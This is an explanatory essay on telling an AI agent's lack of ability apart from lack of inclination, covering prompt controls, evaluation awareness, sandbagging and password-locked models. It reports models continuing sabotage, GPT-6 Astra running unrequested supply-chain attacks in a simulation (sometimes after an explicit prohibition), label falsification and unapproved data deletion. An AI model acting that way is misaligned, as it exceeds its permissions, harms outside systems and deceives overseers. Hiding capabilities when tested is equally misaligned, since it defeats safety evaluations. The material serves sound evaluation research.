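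An evaluator can also start a behaviour and see whether the agent continues it, which is a middle course between leaving the behaviour unmentioned and requesting it. AISI has tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way in a task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. Such a test is useful if the evaluator suspects that an agent can do something but can't start it by itself. For the coding agent, she could open the session with the test program already located and see whether the agent uses it. If the agent uses the program much more often than in ordinary unprompted runs, it probably has trouble getting started.

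### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Comparing two models only on their unprompted rates can also mislead, as a test from September 2026 shows. AISI gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so no real system was at risk. AISI wanted to know whether the models would attack software outside the challenge unasked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates of completed attacks as 29.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

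Astra's higher rate of completed attacks could reflect greater skill, a greater inclination to attack, or both. Suppose that, when told to carry out the same attack in the same simulation, Astra completed it in 73 per cent of runs and Sol in 16 per cent. Each model's unprompted rate would then be about 40 per cent of its instructed rate, and skill would explain the whole difference between them. If instead both completed it in 90 per cent of instructed runs, their unprompted rates would be 32 and 7 per cent of the instructed rate, and skill would explain none of the difference. Neither Help Net Security's account nor OpenAI's summary of the test gives an instructed success rate.

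One might estimate the missing rates from tests in which the models were told to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security tasks, reports such results. Astra's average success rate on long, multi-stage scenarios was 59 per cent, against 27 per cent for Sol. On a set of 226 challenges against real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Astra therefore succeeded a little over twice as often. Since it completed 4.6 times as many unrequested attacks as Sol, greater skill would explain only part of the difference, and Astra would still seem about twice as ready to attack.

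This estimate depends entirely on which tests it draws on. The two models score about the same on Irregular's detection-evasion tasks, at 52 and 51 per cent, but on AISI's simulated network Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Going by the first result, the whole difference would be due to inclination, whereas going by the second, skill could explain all of it. Settling the matter would require instructed runs in the same simulation.

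Counting attempted attacks would also help, since starting an attack takes less skill than finishing one. AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports how many runs reached each of several stages. The share that reached the earliest stage with effects outside the challenge is a better measure of inclination than the share that completed an attack. Some runs used up their budget at an early stage, so a slow model could look more restrained than it was. AISI also defined the stages after the runs, by reading the transcripts. That is understandable for behaviour nobody had catalogued, but a repeat of the study should define them in advance.

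The models also differed in whether they asked for permission during the runs. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked before it attacked. An automated reply left the decision to the model, and Astra sometimes treated this as consent. Sol never asked, so it never received that reply. Both models began with the same prompt, but in many runs Astra also read something close to an invitation. An evaluator can prevent this by having the automated reply refuse permission, or can report the runs with and without a reply separately.

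AISI did vary the instructions for Astra, but to discourage the behaviour rather than request it. OpenAI reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the description of the challenge didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the description more explicitly ruled it out. The first result is 12 per cent, so it presumably uses different runs or a different definition from the figure of 29.2 per cent. The drop is far too large to be chance. A prohibition doesn't take away skill, so most of the attacks in the first set of runs depended on the rules having left the matter open. Only two cases remained, but an agent that attacks after a clear prohibition is a more serious problem than one that exploits an omission.

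AISI regards Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of these results. Astra often considered in its reasoning that its surroundings might not be real. If it attacked only when it was sure they weren't, the rates would be much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test.

Other results in OpenAI's system card are evidence against a general inclination to misbehave in Astra. The company had Astra and Sol each produce the last step of 54,218 past coding conversations from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In Apollo's test, Astra falsified labels in 0.17 per cent of runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Writing a false label takes hardly any skill, so this difference is much easier to attribute to inclination than a difference in completed attacks is. Apollo is more cautious,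 because Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. If Astra is more inclined than Sol to attack, the tendency is therefore probably limited to situations like AISI's, where earlier attempts at a hard challenge have failed and the rules leave a way round it.

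## What an instruction adds besides the request

Agent A's success rate rose from 4 to 82 per cent when the evaluator added a single line, "Run the test suite before you finish", and changed nothing else. The line may make the agent more willing to run the tests, but the agent also learns from it that a test suite exists and that now is the time to use it. The line may also suggest which steps to take, make the extra work seem worthwhile, settle a doubt about whether the agent may start programs, or make the session look like an exam. Any of these could raise the success rate of an agent that was already willing to run the tests.

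The evaluator can supply nearly all of these things without asking for the tests. The premises in the table are the ones from her original argument.

| What the request may supply | Premise it undermines | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the option exists | 3: the agent registered that the act was open to it | Add "The project has a test suite" |
| Its relevance now | 3, or 2 if recognising the relevance is the ability in doubt | Add "Changes to this file have broken other modules before" |
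| A plan | 2: the ability is available in the unprompted situation | Give the test command in the project's notes in every run, and leave it out of the request |
| A reason to spend effort | 4: nothing else stopped it | Add "A correct patch matters more than a quick one" |
| Permission | 4 | Add "You may run any program in this folder" |
| A sign that this is a test | 1: the success is real | Add an unrelated request, "Update the changelog before you finish" |

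These controls can still imply a request. People seldom mention a fact unless they think it useful, so a model that has learned from human writing may take "The project has a test suite" as a hint to run the tests. The evaluator can weaken the hint by also mentioning other facts, such as that the project has a changelog and a style guide.

An instruction can also give permission, which is easy to overlook because the evaluator knows what she would allow and the agent doesn't. In AISI's simulation, when a reply left the decision to GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes treated that as consent. A coding agent may make the opposite mistake and assume it lacks permission. If it was trained not to start programs that nobody mentioned, the request removes a restriction that still applied in the unprompted runs.

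The request about the changelog works as a placebo because it has nothing to do with tests but makes the session look as much like a graded checklist as the original request does. It may also make the agent more careful in general. If A runs the suite much more often with this request than in unprompted runs, part of the original request's effect came from these general changes.

### People who succeed once somebody tells them

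Psychologists have run similar comparisons on people. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays affect neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions at once, so that they add up only at the tumour. Four of the 50 students in a control group thought of it.

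In the fourth experiment, 27 students first memorised three stories as part of what looked like a memory test. One of the stories was about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would go off under a large force, so he divides his army into small groups that converge on the fortress from all sides. After a short break, everyone worked on the tumour puzzle. The instructions for 12 of the students included an extra sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint. Eleven of the 12 solved the puzzle. Of the 15 students whose instructions lacked that sentence, one solved it fully and two solved it in part.

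Students learned from the extra sentence that a story was relevant, but not which one or how to apply it. The hint didn't supply missing knowledge either, since both groups remembered the general's story about equally well (32 and 34 of its 43 statements on average). Twelve of the 15 students without the hint said afterwards that it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories. Gick and Holyoak warn that such reports may reflect hindsight, but the students' failure doesn't suggest that they preferred to leave the puzzle unsolved. They were trying to solve it and already had the relevant knowledge, but didn't see the connection. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, replicated the benefit of the hint and likens the process to remembering to carry out an intention. That comparison suits the coding agent because forgetting to do something, such as posting a letter,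 doesn't mean deciding against it.

In a fifth experiment, 37 students read the general's story without the other two, either before the puzzle or after a first attempt at it. Sixteen solved the puzzle without a hint, and 12 of the other 21 solved it after the researchers suggested using the story. This suggests that a little over half of the initial failures came from not noticing that the story was relevant. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the improvement, because in a group of ten who read an irrelevant story, nobody found the solution after the break.

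*Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* contrasts two hypotheses about young children's use of memory strategies. Under a *production deficiency*, the child doesn't come up with the strategy at the right moment, while under a *mediational deficiency*, the child uses it but benefits less from it than an older child would. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967) studied children who did not silently repeat what they were trying to remember, and found that they could rehearse this way when told to, but many later stopped. *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* reports that preschoolers also rehearsed when encouraged, and that doing so between seeing some pictures and recalling them improved their recall.

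An instruction can make up for a production deficiency but not for a mediational one. Agent A resembles a child with a production deficiency. Agent B succeeded in only 5 per cent of its instructed runs. If it issued a test command in nearly all of those runs, it would resemble a child with a mediational deficiency.

The fact that many children stopped is harder to interpret. They now knew the strategy and how to carry it out, so ignorance can't be the reason. Perhaps they found it tiresome, which would be close to a preference, or never connected it with their better results, or slipped back into an old habit. The evaluator can set up a similar situation by giving A two bug reports in one session and including the request to run the test suite only in the first. If A also runs the suite for the second bug, it probably lacked information in the unprompted runs. If it stops, ignorance of the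 suite is unlikely to be the reason, because the command it used is still in its context. However, it may have taken the request to apply only to the first bug.

Adults at work also do less from day to day than they can when asked. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) compared supermarket cashiers' typical performance (roughly, what they did on an ordinary day) with their maximum performance (what they did in a short test while trying their hardest). The two correlated only weakly. A later meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum job performance, so each measure accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. It also found that ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance.

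An instructed run is much more like a test of maximum performance than like an ordinary day at work. It's therefore a reasonable way to find out what an agent can do, but it predicts the agent's usual behavior poorly. The gap between the two isn't enough to tell us why the agent usually does less than it can. A cashier, for example, may slow down out of boredom, tiredness or a wish to talk to customers, and only some of these are preferences about speed.

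### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

Language models also fail to use what they know. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. These questions test *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people and to use those states in reasoning.

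OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about awareness in 95.6 per cent of the stories, about behaviour in 49.5 per cent and about reasonableness in 15.3 per cent. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given about 50 per cent. GPT-4o was therefore systematically wrong about reasonableness, not just guessing. GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison, scored 98.5, 64.4 and 40.0 per cent on the same three questions.

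The researchers then tried several additions to the prompt with three of the models. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions of behaviour.

| Model | No addition | Advice to consider mental states | "Think step by step" | Reminder of its own answer about awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 47.3 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 96.9 |

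The reminder repeated the question about awareness and the model's own answer, so it contained no fact that the model couldn't produce by itself. Unlike the students with the tumour puzzle, the models seem to have needed more than to know what was relevant, since the general advice also drew attention to mental states and helped very little. The reminder also gave the model a finished first step for that particular story. Success after the reminder shows that a model can get from "Mary doesn't know" to "Mary will pay", but not that it would work out what Mary knows without being prompted. In the same way, an instruction that divides a coding task into steps supplies part of a plan, even if the agent could carry out every step.

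Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, put the same questions to three smaller open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4 per cent of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9 per cent of the behaviour questions, and a reminder raised the second figure to 63.2 per cent. Gu and colleagues had obtained 88.1 and 38.5 per cent for the same model without a reminder, so differences in the set-up can shift these scores by about ten points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing understates what the models can achieve, but add that an improvement doesn't prove that the model already had all the necessary knowledge. This caution seems right, since help can give the model an inference as well as prompt it to make one.

 

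Saxena and colleagues also tested three models on stories where mental states change over time, and gave them a correct table of those states. The best model still answered only 42.2 per cent of the questions correctly, so missing information can't explain most of its errors. All three models are small by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether frontier models have the same problem.

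### Exploring only under some prompts

An agent may also lack a strategy rather than a fact. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had models choose one of five buttons in each round of a game. One button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, and the model had to find the best one. This requires *exploration*, which means sometimes pressing buttons that have done badly so far. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button again after the early rounds in more than 60 per cent of its 500-round games.

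The researchers added a hint to explore to the prompt, replaced the raw record of past rounds with each button's number of presses and average payout, or let GPT-4 reason in writing before it chose. They ran each prompt ten times for 100 rounds and counted a run as a failure if GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half. Five runs failed with the plain prompt, seven with the hint alone, six with the summary alone and five with written reasoning alone. Three failed with all three changes combined, and none failed when the combined prompt also repeated the request to reason.

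Ten runs are too few to tell five failures from seven, but no single addition clearly helped, and the full combination worked. In a further test with 40 longer runs per prompt, removing the summary from the combination raised the failure rate from about 3 to 12 per cent.

An evaluator who tried only the hint might have concluded that GPT-4 couldn't explore. If they had tried only the full combination, they might have decided that it could have explored all along and preferred not to, overlooking that the summary contained some of the bookkeeping GPT-4 would otherwise have had to do.

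These results also complicate the controls for agent A. If A lacks several things at once, supplying them one at a time may change nothing. The evaluator should therefore also start from a prompt that supplies all six things in the table without asking for the tests, and remove them one at a time. The two starting prompts, six additions and six removals make 14 conditions, or 2,800 runs at 200 runs each. Testing all 64 combinations would take 12,800 runs.

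GPT-4 is long out of date, but later studies of exploration support the same conclusion. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that only stated a broad objective with prompts that directly told the model to explore. Without the direct instruction, models often settled early on a poor choice. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models fail at such tasks by default but can succeed when the prompt contains short summary statistics. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that state-of-the-art models still explored too little in three interactive tasks, often doing worse than simple rules of thumb. It helped to give the models regular summaries of what had happened so far.

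### Told but not asked

The most informative single control for agent A is to tell it about the test suite without asking it to run the suite. The evaluator puts "The project has a test suite" where the request stood and makes another 200 runs. These runs are neither unprompted nor instructed, because the prompt points to the tests but doesn't ask for them. If U, T and I are the success rates in the unprompted, told and instructed runs, the share of the gap that telling closes is

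share = (T − U) / (I − U)

Suppose that A, once told that the suite exists, runs it successfully in 150 of 200 runs, or 75 per cent. The share is (75 − 4) / (82 − 4), or 0.91, and it is unlikely to be much below 0.8 even allowing for chance. Most of the gap therefore arose because A had not noticed the suite, so its earlier omissions are little evidence of a preference against testing. The evaluator should still repeat the runs with the suite listed among other facts, in case A took the sentence on its own as a hint to run the tests.

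Now suppose that A runs the suite in 12 of the 200 told runs, or 6 per cent. The share is (6 − 4) / (82 − 4), or about 0.03, and chance is very unlikely to bring it above 0.1. Whether this agent notices that the suite exists explains very little of its behaviour. A preference is now somewhat more likely, but so are the explanations that the evaluator hasn't yet tested, such as that the agent doubts it has permission or doesn't see that this patch needs testing.

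The sentence has to be in the prompt, because agents often pass over information they come across while working. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions to tasks inside the agents' working environments. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came across this text in 97.54 per cent of its runs and used the command in 0.53 per cent. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solution file in about 80 per cent of runs and opened or ran it in 37 to 50 per cent.

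The logs alone don't rule out that the agents chose to do the work themselves, so Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning each time a solution appeared and went unused. That model found no case in which an agent avoided the solution because it suspected a trap. The reasoning generally didn't mention the solution. When the researchers put the solution directly into the prompt, agents used it and completed far more tasks.

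The evidence from Engländer and colleagues suggests that the agents made no decision to ignore such information, although the paper says they habitually decide to. Written reasoning is an incomplete record, so the agents could have decided without writing it down. But as the paper points out, agents that were deliberately avoiding the information shouldn't use it more when they reason more. In Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18 per cent of the solutions it found at low reasoning effort and 46 per cent at high effort. In AppWorld, however, effort made almost no difference.

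A folder listing that includes "tests" is therefore no substitute for telling the coding agent about the test suite. The choice of tools also matters. In these experiments, agents with only a basic command line used the solutions about twice as often as agents that also had a file editor.

### Requests that look like a test

A request may also make a model more likely to infer that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes rigid formatting such as multiple choice, benchmarks memorized in training, and reasoning about the purpose of a prompt. As its title indicates, larger models depend less on format and more on context. The format of "Run the test suite before you finish" is ordinary, but a capable model may infer from the instruction's presence in this bug report that it is being tested.

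*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of two prompt wordings on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. One version has headings like those of a marking scheme and asks the model to show its work, while the other is worded as an ordinary user might write it. Because the two versions differ in their whole style, the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding one request. The evaluator has to measure that effect in her own runs.

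A model that suspects a test may take more care than usual, or it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It may also skip the work and produce what a marker would look for, such as a report that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra frequently remarked about being tested in Apollo's trials, which shows that suspicion is common enough to matter.

*Value Leakage* (2026) provides a scale from 1 to 7 for rating signs that a model suspects it is being tested. A judge model reads the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and assigns the score. Vague signals score 2 or 3, an explicit mention of testing or simulation scores 4, and confident recognition scores 6. For a coding agent, the judge must also be told to ignore remarks about the project's own tests, or it may count every agent that discusses the test suite as suspecting a test. The scale also counts remarks about a "sandbox",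 which is a normal place for a coding agent to work.

Suppose 20 per cent of A's unprompted runs and 22 per cent of its instructed runs score 4 or more for voiced suspicion. Voiced suspicion then can't explain a gap of 78 points. If the figures are 20 and 70 per cent, suspicion might explain much of the gap. It's better to reword the request until suspicion is about equally common in both kinds of run than to compare only the unsuspicious runs, because those that remain unsuspicious after a request may differ in other ways, such as by involving easier bugs. Even with the reworded request, a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

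### When instructed success carries over

If an agent succeeds when instructed, that is good evidence that it had the ability in the unprompted session, provided that both sessions have the same cues, required steps and budget, and the request adds no method. For the coding agent, the test suite should be equally visible in both sessions. The agent should have to find the test program, start it and read the output by itself. The request shouldn't come with more time, a higher effort setting or worked examples. "Run the tests" is suitable wording, but "Run the command in the build folder, then fix whatever fails" supplies a method.

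Runs in which A is told the relevant fact but not asked to act therefore make a better baseline than unprompted runs. The evaluator can compare "The project has a test suite" with "The project has a test suite. Run it." If A succeeds in 12 of 200 runs with the first prompt and 164 of 200 with the second, knowledge that the suite exists can't explain the difference. The difference must come from the request itself, perhaps through obedience alone, or from something that came with it, such as permission.

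She can get closer still by starting from the unprompted sessions. She saves each one just before the agent submits its patch and continues two copies, one with the message "Run the tests" and the other with "Continue". Both copies have read the same files and have the same number of steps left. Suppose that in 120 of 200 saved sessions the agent had already opened a file that gives the test command, and that it runs the suite successfully in 110 of these when asked. In those 110 sessions, it had the means to run the tests when it was about to submit. It may still not have registered running them as an option, since the agents studied by Engländer and colleagues also had the decisive text in view. In the other 80 sessions, the agent may succeed by searching for the command, but then the request started the search.

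## Fine-tuning an agent when instruction is not enough

If agent B issued a test command in only 12 of its 200 instructed runs, it rarely tried, and the evaluator still knows very little about what B can do when it does. She learns just as little from a refusal, since an agent that says it isn't allowed to start programs hasn't tried to start one. She can keep rewording the request but may never find wording that works. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on how the agent responds to a request, because it changes the weights directly to make the behaviour more likely.

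Many evaluators don't have the access they need to fine-tune a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers often limit outside evaluators to sending prompts and reading the outputs. Custom fine-tuning belongs to the deepest of the three levels of access they distinguish. Time is also short. AISI and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. So fine-tuning for an evaluation is mostly limited to developers and people who study models with public weights.

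### Demonstrations and scores

For supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator needs demonstrations. For a coding agent, these are records of whole sessions in which somebody fixes a bug, finds the test program, runs it and responds to the output. Training then lowers the quantity

loss = − Σ log P(next token of the demonstration | everything before it)

where the sum covers the tokens that the agent itself should produce. Afterwards she tests the agent on projects that appear in none of the demonstrations, because otherwise it could succeed by repeating a memorised command.

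This formula does not measure whether the patch worked. Training makes the agent act more like the demonstrator, whether the demonstrator is good or bad, so the demonstrations have to be at least as good as the ability the evaluator is looking for. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no direct way to discover a behaviour that its demonstrations lack. The demonstrations may come from people, from an automated search or from a model's own best attempts, and these sources contain very different information. A report that supervised fine-tuning failed therefore means little unless the evaluator states where her demonstrations came from.

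Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, which helps when the evaluator can recognise success but can't produce it. In a common version, the agent makes a group of attempts at each task, and training makes an attempt more or less likely in proportion to

reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

If every attempt scores zero, all these differences are zero and the weights don't change. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the same problem with a graph-search puzzle. Denser rewards, incentives for varied attempts and better assignment of credit all failed if the model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier puzzles to the training set eventually enabled the model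 to solve the hard ones.

Reinforcement learning therefore depends on how often the agent already succeeds. If its success rate is p, a group of k attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Agent B, at 5 per cent, would produce a success in about a third of its groups of eight. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would produce one in about one group in 125. An evaluator who stopped after 100 groups would have a 45 per cent chance of seeing no successes to reward.

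She can also combine the two methods. A few demonstrations produce the first successes, and rewards then make successes more frequent. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Llama models learned substantially from reinforcement learning under weak supervision only after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and that fine-tuning on final answers was not enough. This suggests that the coding agent's demonstrations should show how to find the test program as well as the command that starts it.

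### Password-locked models

To test whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need a model that they know has one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. By their informal definition, a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but she may not put a French–English dictionary in the prompt. A capability is *hidden* from her if the model possesses it but she doesn't know a reasonable prompt that brings it out.

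The researchers hid capabilities behind a password by training a model on two kinds of example:

- password + problem + password → a strong model's answer
- the problem without the password → a weak model's answer

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To teach the model to respond to this sentence and not to any odd addition, the researchers put a wrong password in the prompts of 80 per cent of the weak-answer examples. For programming tasks, they trained a version of Deepseek 7B to give good answers with the password and to imitate the much smaller Pythia-1B without it. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. Because they could measure how well the model did with the password, they knew how much performance there was to recover.

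On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than the letter of the right option and is harder to memorise.

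Demonstrations also restored abilities that they didn't cover. Training on one area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, restored the others completely. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped with the other, even when each had its own password. But the models with several passwords were less firmly locked to begin with, and on MMLU the transfer varied by subject.

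Poor demonstrations limited the recovery. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model for these tasks, it became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, however many answers they added. They note that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Good demonstrations can also be inadequate. In a task that involved explaining bugs in code, training on reference explanations left a large gap, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate them well, whereas training on the strong model's own answers closed it. An evaluator therefore needs good demonstrations that the agent can copy.

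Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining errors. In one simple scheme, the model answered 640 problems and trained on the best 64 answers, and the researchers repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and so it gave few good answers to reward. When the locked model had learned to output random tokens, there were no good answers to reward. Training first on some medium-quality demonstrations often produced high scores in fewer steps.

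### Fine-tuning against cheaper methods

Fine-tuning takes more work than writing a better prompt, so it matters how much more ability it reveals. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared it with simpler methods. They put solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it (prefilling), or added a fixed pattern to the network's internal activations (activation steering). They tested ordinary password-locked models and models with a stronger lock made by *circuit-breaking*, which reroutes the activations so that the hidden knowledge doesn't reach the output. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, the prompting methods recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only forms of fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. The paper recommends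 fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

The result about steering hasn't held up. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured how far a model's activations lay along the direction that separates locked from unlocked answers. In one small model, a weak push had little effect; accuracy stayed low until they had moved the activations about 60 per cent of the way to the unlocked value, and then rose sharply. When they set the activations to the unlocked value, they recovered 99 and 94 per cent of the lost accuracy in two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The method failed on a circuit-broken model. It also needs a recording of the model's activations during proper performance, or at least some examples of proper answers, so it may be of little help with an agent that has never run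 this project's tests.

Fine-tuning doesn't always do better than a good prompt. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Mistral models with the two kinds of lock from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers ± the spread over five training runs.

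| Model | Five solved examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 57.8 | 28.2 ± 17.1 |
| Password-locked, instruction-following version | 51.4 | 17.8 ± 4.2 |
| Circuit-broken, base version | 26.8 | 58.4 ± 2.3 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-following version | 28.1 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |

Fine-tuning did much worse than five examples in the prompt on the password-locked models, although the results of Greenblatt and colleagues would lead one to expect it to unlock them. The training settings may explain part of this, and so may the multiple-choice format, for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations. With a spread of 17 points, one run on the first model could easily score 15 per cent and the next 45, so an evaluator who trains once and gets a low score may just have been unlucky. She should repeat the training several times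 and also try methods that need fewer resources, particularly because neither method was best on all four models.

### Planted and natural restrictions

Nobody gave the coding agent a password, so these experiments are relevant to it only if the restrictions that researchers plant resemble those that ordinary training produces.

A general argument suggests that the origin shouldn't matter much. Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers a model that does badly in one situation and well in a similar one. If little information separates the two situations, the essay considers it plausible, though not proven, that a small change to the weights could carry the good behaviour over, and that a few examples could produce that change.

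Some experiments support it. Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the password with a difference in the task, so that a model gave good answers to mathematics problems in English and poor ones to problems in Spanish with formulas in plain text. A few demonstrations restored good answers just as easily. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly when the prompt contained a certain kind of cue, worded in various ways. The model answered 85 per cent of questions correctly without the cue and 4 per cent with it, and intervening on its activations recovered 99 per cent of the difference. They call this arguably more natural than a password, and it is, but they still rewarded right answers in one situation and wrong ones in the other, so the model had practised both.

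Other results suggest that planted restrictions are unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on a toy task, locking some from the start of training and others only afterwards. The first group needed two to four times as much data to unlock. On two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's bad answers slightly improved the locked model, which suggests that almost any further training can loosen such a lock. Most importantly, the researchers had deliberately trained the strong answers into the model, so these were probably easier to elicit than an ability that nobody had exercised. They conclude that their results are less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation. This is a serious limitation for the evaluator, because an agent that skips tests out of habit may have had very little practice at running them.

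How broadly a model's performance is restricted also affects which demonstrations will restore it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a much smaller Llama. One imitated it on many kinds of task, and the other only on hacking challenges in which the list of tools had its usual formatting. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the tested task restored the performance of both models. Demonstrations of most other tasks also helped the broadly restricted model but barely helped the narrowly restricted one. If the coding agent skips tests only when it repairs bugs, fine-tuning it on demonstrations of writing new features may therefore not correct the problem.

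That single demonstration raised the narrowly restricted model's success at hacking by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Some unrestricted models also improved by 10 points or more. A large gain after training is therefore poor evidence that something had been holding the model back, since the training may have added some of the ability. The researchers also kept the training checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation, which tends to inflate the result.

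It seems best to try a method on many kinds of restriction before relying on it. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests tools for finding hidden behaviours in models, reports that the way researchers trained a behaviour into a model strongly affected how hard it was to find, and that results from one kind of training often failed to carry over to another. Nobody knows which kind of training produces behaviours most like the habits of a frontier agent.

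### When training fails as well

If an agent still fails after all this, the evaluator has to work out why. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has published guidelines that sort failures by how easy they are to fix.

- *Spurious* failures don't reflect the agent's underlying ability. A bug fix, a little training or a small change to the harness removes them, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks. A harness that cuts off the end of the instructions is an example.
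- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. An agent may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use what it read earlier in the session.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix that helps on some tasks and does harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less will cause mistakes elsewhere.

METR gives some signs of a spurious failure that comes from the agent's disposition. An attentive person without special expertise can spot and correct it, and the agent keeps erring in the same direction, such as by always assuming that a task is easier than it is. Evaluators should fix such failures even during the final test, by repairing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They should try to fix real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but count any that remain in the final test as failures.

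One of METR's examples of a spurious failure is almost exactly the coding agent's omission: an agent submits its answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left. The classification suits METR's purpose of estimating what someone could get out of a model with moderate effort, because a user could easily add a reminder. But an evaluator who wants to know why the agent skipped the tests can't count the run as a success, since that would assume the ability she is trying to establish. She has to make the repair and run the task again. METR also says it hasn't confirmed by experiment that the three categories are natural ones, and it describes its recommendations as informed guesses.

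AISI's protocol deals more with how researchers run and report elicitation experiments. They should report negative results as well as positive ones, keep test material out of the training data, and account for differences between the training tasks and the test tasks. They should also find and fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would, so a test with one plain prompt can badly underestimate an agent's ability. The techniques AISI lists include tools, prompts, choosing the best of several answers and having copies of a model criticise each other, but not fine-tuning, so an agent can fail with all of them before anyone has tried training it.

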